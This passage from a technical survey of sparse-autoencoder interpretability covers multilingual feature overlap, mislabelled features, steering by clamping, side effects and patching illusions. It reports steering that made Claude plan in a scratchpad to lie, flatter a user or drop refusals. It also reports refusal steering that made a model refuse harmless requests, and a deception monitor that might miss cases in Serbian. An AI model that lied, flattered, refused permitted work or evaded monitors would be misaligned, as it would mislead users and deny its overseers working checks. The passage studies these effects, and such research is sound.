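Serbian is particularly useful for this purpose because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences from news reports, children's books and travel guides, with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of about the same length, then ran Gemma 3 27B on all the versions and recorded which features were active on the last token.

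If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features for two texts, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. The table gives the average over all the model's layers.

| What differs between the two texts | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
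| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Alphabet, wording, language and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

These dictionaries have between 10 and 20 active features on an average token. If two texts have 15 each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share eight or nine features, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share three or four. The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, so the extra five or so shared features probably reflect meaning. The overlap between these two texts was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57, and declined towards the output.

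*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier study with only 30 sentences, compared models of different sizes. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, the overlap was 0.50 between the two Serbian versions of a sentence and about 0.42 between unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these overlaps were 0.65 and 0.21. The difference due to meaning therefore grew from about 0.08 to 0.44, although the overlap between versions of the same sentence rose by only 0.15.

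Overlap also depends on the length of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, revisited Anthropic's comparisons of translated texts and found that overlap rose with length. One explanation they consider is that spurious activations dominate the score, for example weak activations when the model has little confidence or when the dictionary is imperfect. The effect of length makes it risky to compare overlaps from different studies, but it doesn't explain the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 in the table, because Karne matched the lengths of the unrelated sentences to within three words.

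### Labels that fail in Serbian

A high overlap between sets is weak evidence about any one feature. Karne therefore selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a subject rather than a language or particular wording. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian version. The table shows how often the features were inactive on each version, at four of the model's 62 layers.

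| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on English paraphrases. Part of this difference arises because Karne chose only features that were active on another English version and another Russian version of the same sentence. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between Serbian's two alphabets. At the same layer, the features failed to activate on Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as on otherwise identical Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English,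 Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

The order of the columns matches how common each form of text is online. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. About 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic, according to a 2016 estimate. This suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text that were less common in the model's training data, although the study didn't vary that data to test this. The concept may also have activated a different feature. Karne suggests that on rare forms of text, a more general feature might activate in place of the expected one. A narrower feature for Serbian might do the same through absorption.

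Either way, the labels don't indicate that a feature may be less reliable in some languages. Someone who used a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model, and tested it only in English, would not know how often it misses deception in Serbian. Karne proposes showing the labelling model examples in several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts.

### Features for the languages themselves

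A model that translates a sentence has to keep its meaning and change its language, so we would expect some features to depend on the language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them using parallel texts in ten languages and open dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each feature $s$ for each language $L$ by

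$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average strength on text in that language and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average strength across the others. In most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest. The score can also pick out features that aren't exclusive to one language, since average strengths of 50 and 30 give a higher score than 15 and 0. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

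These features respond to the surrounding text as well as to the word itself. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more strongly after a Spanish beginning than they did alone, and activated the features for their own languages less strongly. The change was larger for French, which is closer to Spanish, and in deeper layers. Removing a language's top two features from the activations made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on its predictions in other languages.

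Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether features like these represent a language or its writing system. They used a measure that doesn't depend on how strong a feature is. If $p_L$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls in language $L$, based on how often it is active, then its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_L p_L \ln p_L.$$

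The entropy of a feature's activity across languages is 0 if the feature is active in only one language and $\ln 10$, about 2.3, if it is equally active in ten. Verma and colleagues selected the features with low entropy, then converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters and selected again. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the set for the converted text shared almost no features with the set for English. Even removing the accents from the converted Hindi produced a largely different set. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the set much less, and the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script.

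This result is compatible with the overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian alphabets because the studies measured different things. Karne counted all the active features, while Verma and colleagues counted only those that distinguish one language from another, which are the most likely to respond to a script. The texts also differ, since both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use, whereas models are rarely trained on Hindi or Chinese text produced by an automatic converter. The low overlap doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand the converted text, because it persisted in larger models that translated that text fairly well. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) adds that Latin script covers a broad region of the representation space, while other scripts form smaller clusters.

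Other experiments are consistent with the idea that models combine shared features for meaning with separate features for language. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active, and they activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a related method and found that models process equivalent questions similarly across languages. Changing a few language features in the last layers was enough to change the language of the answer.

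### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammar is a harder test than landmarks because languages express it in different ways. English usually marks the past tense with "-ed", while other languages may use a prefix, a separate word or a change within the verb. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied concepts such as tense, number and gender in 23 languages. They trained one autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using mostly English text, and another on Aya 23 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. For each concept in each language, they trained a linear probe, then ranked the features by their estimated influence on the probe's output.

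Among the 32 most influential features for a concept, the overlap between languages reached 50%. One feature was among the top 32 for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, although more than 90% of Llama's training text was English. Setting every feature shared by at least two languages to zero reduced the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to guessing. Zeroing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64%, so a small group of features carried most of the information.

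Brinkmann and colleagues also checked whether these features were specific to one concept. On average, two grammatical concepts had 13.9% of their shared features in common. For masculine gender and singular number, the figure was 40.6%, which makes sense because many languages express both in a single ending or pronoun, such as "il" in French.

The probes are the researchers' own classifiers, however, and not part of the language model. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the text that the model wrote. (They also changed the grammar of translations by clamping single features, with mixed success.)

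### Running a text autoencoder on pictures

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts pictures as well as text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on photographs of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text alone.

The autoencoder can run on a picture because its encoder needs only a list of numbers of the right length. A model that accepts pictures typically divides them into patches and converts each patch into a list as long as the one for a token. The layers then process patches and tokens in the same way, so the residual stream has $D$ entries for either, and the formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$ works for both.

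Nothing in the training ensures that the results are meaningful. Suppose that the activations for every picture contain a component $v$ that text lacks. If $x$ is the rest of the activations, the encoder's reading for feature $i$ becomes

$$w_i \cdot (x + v) + b_i = (w_i \cdot x + b_i) + w_i \cdot v.$$

If the first part is −2 on a typical picture and $w_i \cdot v$ is 3, the feature will have a strength of 1 on pictures of bridges, singers and breakfast. A component like this would be enough to explain why some features respond to pictures regardless of what they show.

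A control picture helps remove uninformative features, because they are active on it too. With a photograph of Taylor Swift as the control, the two features ranked just below the Golden Gate Bridge feature respond to places and things in San Francisco and to the city's phone numbers. A photograph of the bridge doesn't normally contain a phone number, so these features seem to represent the city more generally. The next feature responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. But a single control picture can't identify every uninformative feature, and it can also eliminate a useful one, such as a feature for famous sights and people.

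The larger weakness is that people chose the pictures. Templeton and colleagues show examples that activate a feature weakly or strongly, but their specificity scores are for text. A feature can do well on a few pictures and still have low specificity in a large collection. If 50 of 100,000 pictures show the Golden Gate Bridge, a feature that is active on 45 of them and on 0.1% of the others would seem excellent in a small demonstration. In the whole collection, it would also be active on about 100 other pictures, so only 31% of the pictures that activate it would show the bridge. A fair test would use randomly chosen pictures and add difficult ones, such as the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which is also a red suspension bridge. It would also separate photographs from pictures with a readable caption, since the feature might be responding to the written name.

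Templeton and colleagues are optimistic about the result because pictures are so different from the autoencoder's training data. If features keep their meaning despite such a large change, they may also keep it in other situations that researchers didn't anticipate. The Serbian results are a reason for caution, since features often failed to respond to a sentence when only its language changed, and at layer 53 they failed more often in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. The two findings are compatible because a successful picture shows that a feature can respond to a new kind of input, whereas the Serbian study measured how often features failed to.

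Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to vision and speech models. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this changes what a feature describes, so comparisons have to use methods suited to the same kind of data. An image feature, for example, needs to be compared with other methods of interpreting visual representations, and results on text tokens can't replace that comparison.

### From vulnerable code to hidden cameras

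The insecure-code feature is active on vulnerable programs, and also on general discussion of vulnerabilities and pictures of people getting past security measures. Another feature, in the largest dictionary, responds to discussion of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also activates on pictures of hidden cameras and audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

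None of these pictures shows a backdoor in the technical sense. The feature may represent something more abstract, such as a device that secretly gives someone access. Or it may respond to several things connected with spying, and we came up with the common description after seeing the pictures. The examples fit both explanations. To choose between them, researchers would have to state the abstract concept first and then predict which new images the feature responds to. A feature for secret access should respond to a concealed passage into a castle, but not to a security camera in plain view or an ordinary necklace.

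Templeton and colleagues suggest that features that respond to both discussion and examples of a concept could help with safety. If the autoencoder's training text discusses a danger in general terms, the resulting feature might also detect specific cases that the text never mentioned. They describe these observations as very preliminary.

The same breadth makes the insecure-code feature harder to use as a detector. It could be active because a model is writing a vulnerable program, explaining how to fix one or summarising a news story about hackers. Catching only the first case would require more information, such as whether the feature is active on the code itself. Comparing matched pairs of programs would help. For example, a program that pastes a user's input directly into a database command is open to attack, while one that passes the input separately is much safer. If the feature is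 equally active on both, it is responding to the subject of database security rather than to the flaw.

### Following what a function does

Programs make it possible to change meaning while leaving almost all the text the same. Templeton and colleagues used this to test feature 697,189 in the smallest dictionary, which is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on the name "bar" if the program defines "bar" as addition, but inactive if the definition uses multiplication. This alone could be a response to a nearby plus sign, so they also tried a function that does no arithmetic itself:

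```
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y
def goo(x, y):
    return x * y
def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)
tmp = bar(1, 2)
```

Here the feature is active on "bar", which adds because it calls "foo". When the researchers changed "bar" to call "goo" instead, the feature was no longer active on it. Both programs contain a plus sign, a multiplication sign and the same three function names, so to produce this pattern the model must have determined what "foo" and "goo" do and passed the result to "bar".

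The test of the addition feature is stronger evidence of abstraction than the pictures of hidden cameras, because the label predicts when the feature should be inactive as well as active. Clamping the addition and insecure-code features also changes the model's output in the expected direction. But the test covers only a few short programs with one function calling another. Longer chains of calls would show how far the model can follow a definition. Functions that add without a plus sign, for instance by subtracting a negative number, would test whether the feature represents the operation or depends on the symbol somewhere in the chain.

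Many code features are much less general, such as the Python syntax features that didn't carry over to Haskell. This can reflect a difference between the languages rather than a fault in the feature. Python puts a function's inputs in brackets after its name, while Haskell usually writes them without brackets, so a feature for the opening bracket of a function call would have little to respond to in Haskell. Templeton and colleagues suspect that more abstract features generally cover more programming languages, but they had found only one clear example, the code-error feature, which also works in C and Scheme.

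## Steering: raising or lowering a feature to see what the model does

A feature could respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in every language and in photographs without affecting anything the model writes. To find out what a feature does, researchers steer the model. They change its activations along the feature's direction while it runs, then compare the output with the model's normal output. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature does what its label suggests, strengthening it should make the model write about the bridge.

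### Clamping a feature

Templeton and colleagues steer by clamping, which holds one feature at a fixed strength. They do the following for every token, in the prompt as well as the reply:

1. Run the model up to the autoencoder's layer and take the activations $h$.
2. Run the autoencoder to get the feature strengths and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and store the reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$.
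3. Change the chosen feature from its current strength $f$ to the chosen strength $c$, leave all other features alone, and compute the new reconstruction.
4. Add the stored error to the new reconstruction and run the remaining layers on the result.

If the feature's direction $d$ has length one, step 3 changes the reconstruction by $(c-f)d$. The later layers therefore receive

$$h' = \hat{h} + (c-f)\,d + e = h + (c-f)\,d.$$

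Without step 4, the experiment would mix the feature's effect with the damage from leaving out the error, and that damage was considerable for GPT-4. The chosen strength can also be negative, although the encoder never produces negative strengths. A negative strength subtracts the feature's direction from the activations.

Templeton and colleagues give strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum on the autoencoder's training data. As an invented example, suppose the residual stream vector has a typical length of 64, and a feature with a maximum of 4 is at 0 on a text about cooking. Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum adds 40 units along its direction. If this direction is perpendicular to the existing vector, the length grows from 64 to about 75. Language models usually rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer uses it, so a large addition also shrinks everything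 that was there before.

| Strength (multiple of maximum) | Units added | Original content left after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 40 | 85% |
| 100 | 400 | 16% |

Templeton and colleagues typically tried strengths between −10 and 10, and the strength they needed varied by feature. At around ±100, the model usually produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Judging from the table, one reason may be that little of the original content would reach the later layers intact.

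Some researchers add a fixed amount to a feature instead of clamping it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does so because clamping can push in opposite directions on different tokens. Clamping a feature to 4 raises it on a token where it was 0 but lowers it on one where it was 6. The methods also differ at zero, where clamping removes the feature and adding does nothing. Strengths from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

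### The demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet

The table lists ten of the experiments that Templeton and colleagues report.

| Feature | Strength | What Claude does |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Describes itself as the bridge |
| Transport infrastructure | 5 | Suggests crossing a bridge to reach a shop down the street |
| Code error | 3 | Invents an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | Ignores a real bug and gives the output that correct code would produce |
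| Addition | 5 | Gives 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Insecure code | 5 | Writes a program with two memory flaws |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Calls a user who claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | Plans, in a scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Stops claiming that it has forgotten a word |
| AI assistant | −2 | Calls itself a person |

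The insecure program copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The text has 13 characters, but C marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Claude normally wrote code that reserved 14 bytes and released them afterwards. With the insecure-code feature set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote code that reserved only 13 bytes, so the copy overran the buffer by one byte, and the code never released the memory.

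The code-error experiment at −5 used the function with the misspelt name "rihgt". When the researchers added a marker for the start of a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They note that this result is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

In the internal-conflict experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but Claude normally replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

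Steering can also weaken refusals that a model learned in training.

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude with a strengthened Golden Gate Bridge feature. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, explains that Anthropic added the feature's direction to the model's representation of every word. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and, when asked for a love story, wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The edit, which Anthropic called "a precise, surgical change", altered the activations along only one direction, but it affected most replies, which mentioned the bridge even when it was irrelevant.

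### From a changed output to a feature's meaning

Templeton and colleagues consider these results compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features. They based the labels only on texts where each feature was active, then steered on prompts where it was inactive. Steering therefore tested the labels in new situations, where they could have turned out to be wrong.

The addition experiment is particularly convincing because the label predicts one specific wrong answer. If steering had merely damaged the model, the model would be unlikely to answer 3 and explain that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The insecure-code experiment is weaker because a missing byte and unreleased memory are security flaws that a generally worse programmer would also introduce by mistake. The internal-conflict experiment is weaker still as evidence for its label, because the honesty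 feature had a similar effect.

The experiments also had to use strengths that the features almost never reach by themselves. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is because they change one feature at a time, whereas several related features would normally be active together. If so, a stronger push on one feature makes up for the missing ones. They didn't test this explanation, and the results mostly show how Claude responds to activations that don't occur in normal use. (Setting an active feature to zero is a less extreme test.)

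A few selected successes among millions of features also reveal little about how often steering works. To avoid this problem, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) draws 300 live features at random from each dictionary, keeps those with a valid label, and steers each on three prompts. GPT-5.1 then rates on a five-point scale whether the steered text is more related to the label than the normal text is. A rating of 3 means no difference, and 4 or more counts as a success.

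In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with open dictionaries of about 32,000 features per layer. A coffee feature in layer 18 worked as expected. At a steering strength of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, it no longer mentioned coffee when prompted about a Swedish breakfast item grown in Brazil. Other features needed strengths of 10 or 15. Steering early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering late layers often had little effect.

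Ronge and colleagues also found a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" that responds more generally to the letters "coff". Steered at −20, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". This matched the feature's activity but contradicted its label, and someone who tried only prompts about coffee could easily have missed it. The study presents individual examples rather than a representative sample, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

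### Side effects

*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested steering more systematically, using 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured the effects on multiple-choice tests. Between −5 and 5, which they called the "sweet spot", Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on general knowledge changed little. Outside that range, it dropped sharply.

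Some effects within the range were expected. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although the feature doesn't seem to be active on text about immigration. Steering a feature for immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9%.

Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The feature's label only describes the subject of the texts that activate it, so you can't tell from it whether strengthening the feature will make the model more or less biased. Two other features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%.

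Ronge and colleagues object that accuracy might stay high in the sweet spot because the features have little effect there. The changes in political answers show that this isn't true of every feature, but it could still be true of many of the 29. The study is also limited by its use of only ten samples per question to estimate accuracy. The researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so a steered feature might change how the model understands a question rather than which answer it favours.

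Other studies also found side effects. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The model refused harmless requests more often and scored lower on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of steering against social bias, reports that steering mainly suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Overall scores did not show this difference.

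Some side effects of steering arise because feature directions in the dictionary overlap. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/64, so a push of 40 units along one changes the projection onto the other by around 0.6. For a related feature with a cosine of 0.5, the change is 20, five times the maximum in the example. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary need much less strength than isolated ones to produce a given change in behaviour, such as refusing a request. This is probably because the push also strengthens the neighbours. When a feature is easy to steer, part of the effect may therefore come from other features.

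The effect of a single feature can also differ between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measured how interventions on individual features changed the output on different prompts. The changes rarely followed one consistent direction, and they were especially diffuse for features that seem to help with copying or with linking items in a prompt, since the right output for those operations depends on the prompt. Steering such features by a fixed amount may be a poor way to control those operations.

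### Features that detect and features that produce

In some cases, a feature's label doesn't match its effect because some features mainly respond to what the model has just read, while others mainly influence what it writes next. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) calls these input features and output features, and scores each feature on both roles.

Both scores start from the feature's direction. Multiplying the direction by the model's output weights gives a list of the 20 tokens that it promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering. In each run, they take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

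$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Its calculation needs no examples of the concept.

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with this feature had no relevant effect on a story beginning "She saw a", while strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength the model just repeated "hair".

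Features rarely scored highly on both measures. In the first half of the two Gemma 2 models, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. This agrees with what Liu and Deng found from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. In the layers between, both scores were usually low. Yet Templeton and colleagues took their features from a layer halfway through Claude, and these steered the model effectively. The output score can miss such features because it measures only the effect on the next token, and only for tokens that the feature's direction promotes without help from later layers.

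Selecting features by output score improved steering considerably. Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Choosing equally small groups at random made no significant difference. Counting these tokens favours the method somewhat, because the output score uses the same lists. AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, is a fairer test. Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

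*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activity best matches a behaviour doesn't give the best steering. Features whose directions resemble a linear probe's were often about equally effective, which suggests that feature splitting had divided the concept among them.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the coefficients that researchers use to select features with the measured effects of small steering changes. In four sets of results, the median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the median steering effect. The coefficient also had the wrong sign for 50%, 43%, 21% and 40% of the pairs of tasks and features. In the worst case, then, it was no better than chance at predicting whether strengthening a feature would make the answer more or less likely.

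### An edit that works by an unused route

Steering may have the predicted effect even if the model normally produces the behaviour in a different way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the model's run on another. For example, if copying activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" makes the model answer "Paris", those activations matter for the answer. Patching can also copy only the part of the activations that lies along one direction.

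Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that returns its input $x$ unchanged. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we take the component of the hidden values along the direction halfway between the first two units and copy it from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1.

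| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after patching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is exactly what it would be for an input of 5. But $h_3$, the unit the network uses, is still 1. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch transferred part of that difference to the dormant unit. Copying either of the first two units alone would not have changed the output.

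Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and then that John gave some milk to someone, the model names Mary as the recipient, partly by tracking the order of the two names. The researchers trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would reverse this order information. On average, the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%, so the layer as a whole doesn't seem to carry the order information to the output.

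The layer converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. After the researchers removed the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the direction had represented something that the model uses, removing that part should have made little difference. Another trained direction, in the residual stream, passed this test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5% after the correction.

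Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its hidden units can swap the roles of the misleading direction and the genuine one. They consider the GPT-2 case more secure because a similar rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

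Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) why patching one part of the activations can have a larger effect than patching all of them. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the layer would contribute roughly −55%.

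Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to select such parts. On film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In six small models, the trained directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect. Training them to match the effect of replacing the input, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that a direction represents the concept.

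A sparse autoencoder has some protection against these problems. Its training doesn't reward effects on the output, and its directions have to reconstruct activations that occur in practice, so a dormant component would increase the reconstruction error. Clamping removes some of this protection. In the tiny network, setting the dormant unit to 2 changes the output from 1 to 5 without changing the disconnected unit. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum may similarly trigger responses in later layers that never occur in normal use. Researchers who raise the strength until the output changes are also selecting by hand for a large effect.

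### Controls for a steering experiment

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several controls, each addressing a different alternative explanation. The table lists these and others that follow from the problems above.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Run the whole procedure without changing the feature | The procedure itself alters the output |
| Keep the reconstruction error | Damage from the reconstruction causes the effect |
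| Steer random features and directions by the same length | Any push of this size would have the effect |
| Use strengths that occur naturally | The effect exists only at unnatural strengths |
| Choose features at random and predict their effects in advance | The examples are rare successes |
| Use prompts that played no part in choosing the feature or strength | The effect depends on particular wording |
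| Measure unrelated behaviour and general ability | The feature affects much more than its concept |

Matching the length of a push is difficult because activations vary in length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined a Qwen model whose activations had an average length of 1,577 on prompt tokens and about 840 on reply tokens. A push of 1,000 was therefore 63% of the average length in the prompt and 119% in the reply. The study compared its chosen features with a random feature and with up to 50 random directions at the same strength.

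Random controls can have strong effects of their own. He et al. strengthened a refusal feature in Qwen3 and found that the model refused more unsafe requests. When they steered a random feature instead, refusals of both safe and unsafe requests fell sharply, so steering a random feature does not simply make the model refuse more. But they counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, so an incoherent reply containing such a phrase would also count.

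Side effects on closely related behaviour need separate tests. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three requirements for steering and apply them to making a model refuse fewer harmless requests. First, the model should remain fluent and keep its unrelated abilities. Second, it should still refuse harmful requests. Third, it should also refuse harmful requests that differ from those in the original tests.

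A convincing experiment on the insecure-code feature would use many programming tasks and compare steering this feature with steering other code features at the same push length. Reviewers who don't know which feature the researchers steered would count security flaws and ordinary bugs separately. If both increased equally, the feature might just make Claude a worse programmer in general.

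## Tracing whether the model itself uses the feature

Clamping the insecure-code feature made Claude 3 Sonnet reserve one byte too few, but the feature may play no part when Claude makes the same mistake without steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a successful edit is not enough evidence to settle this. Researchers therefore start with text the model wrote without steering and work out which of the active features that text depended on.

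### Ablation and attribution

The most direct method is ablation. Researchers run the model on a prompt, set one feature to zero at one token, and measure how the prediction changes. They usually measure the change in logits, the scores the model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. To learn why a model preferred answer A to answer B, researchers look at the logit difference, $L_A - L_B$.

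Ablation needs a separate run for every active feature at every token. If 300 features are active on each of 15 tokens, that is 4,500 runs. Attribution estimates all the effects at once. Researchers calculate the gradient $g$ of the logit difference, which gives the rate at which the difference changes with each entry of the residual stream. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$f_i \,(g \cdot d_i),$$

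where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $f_i$ its strength. If moving one unit along the direction raises the logit difference by 0.5, and the feature has a strength of 3, its attribution is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 logits. According to this estimate, the odds of A against B would be about 4.5 times lower without the feature.

The estimate assumes the slope stays the same down to zero. Suppose later layers respond only to the part of the feature's strength above 2. The slope at 3 is still 0.5, but setting the feature to zero lowers the difference by only 0.5 logits. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution to shortlist features and then ablated them.

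Researchers could apply this to the insecure-code feature by taking a program that Claude wrote without steering and that contains the one-byte error. After `malloc(strlen(str1)`, the next token either closes the bracket, which creates the error, or begins "+ 1", which avoids it. If ablating the feature shifted the prediction towards "+ 1", the feature contributed to the error.

### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

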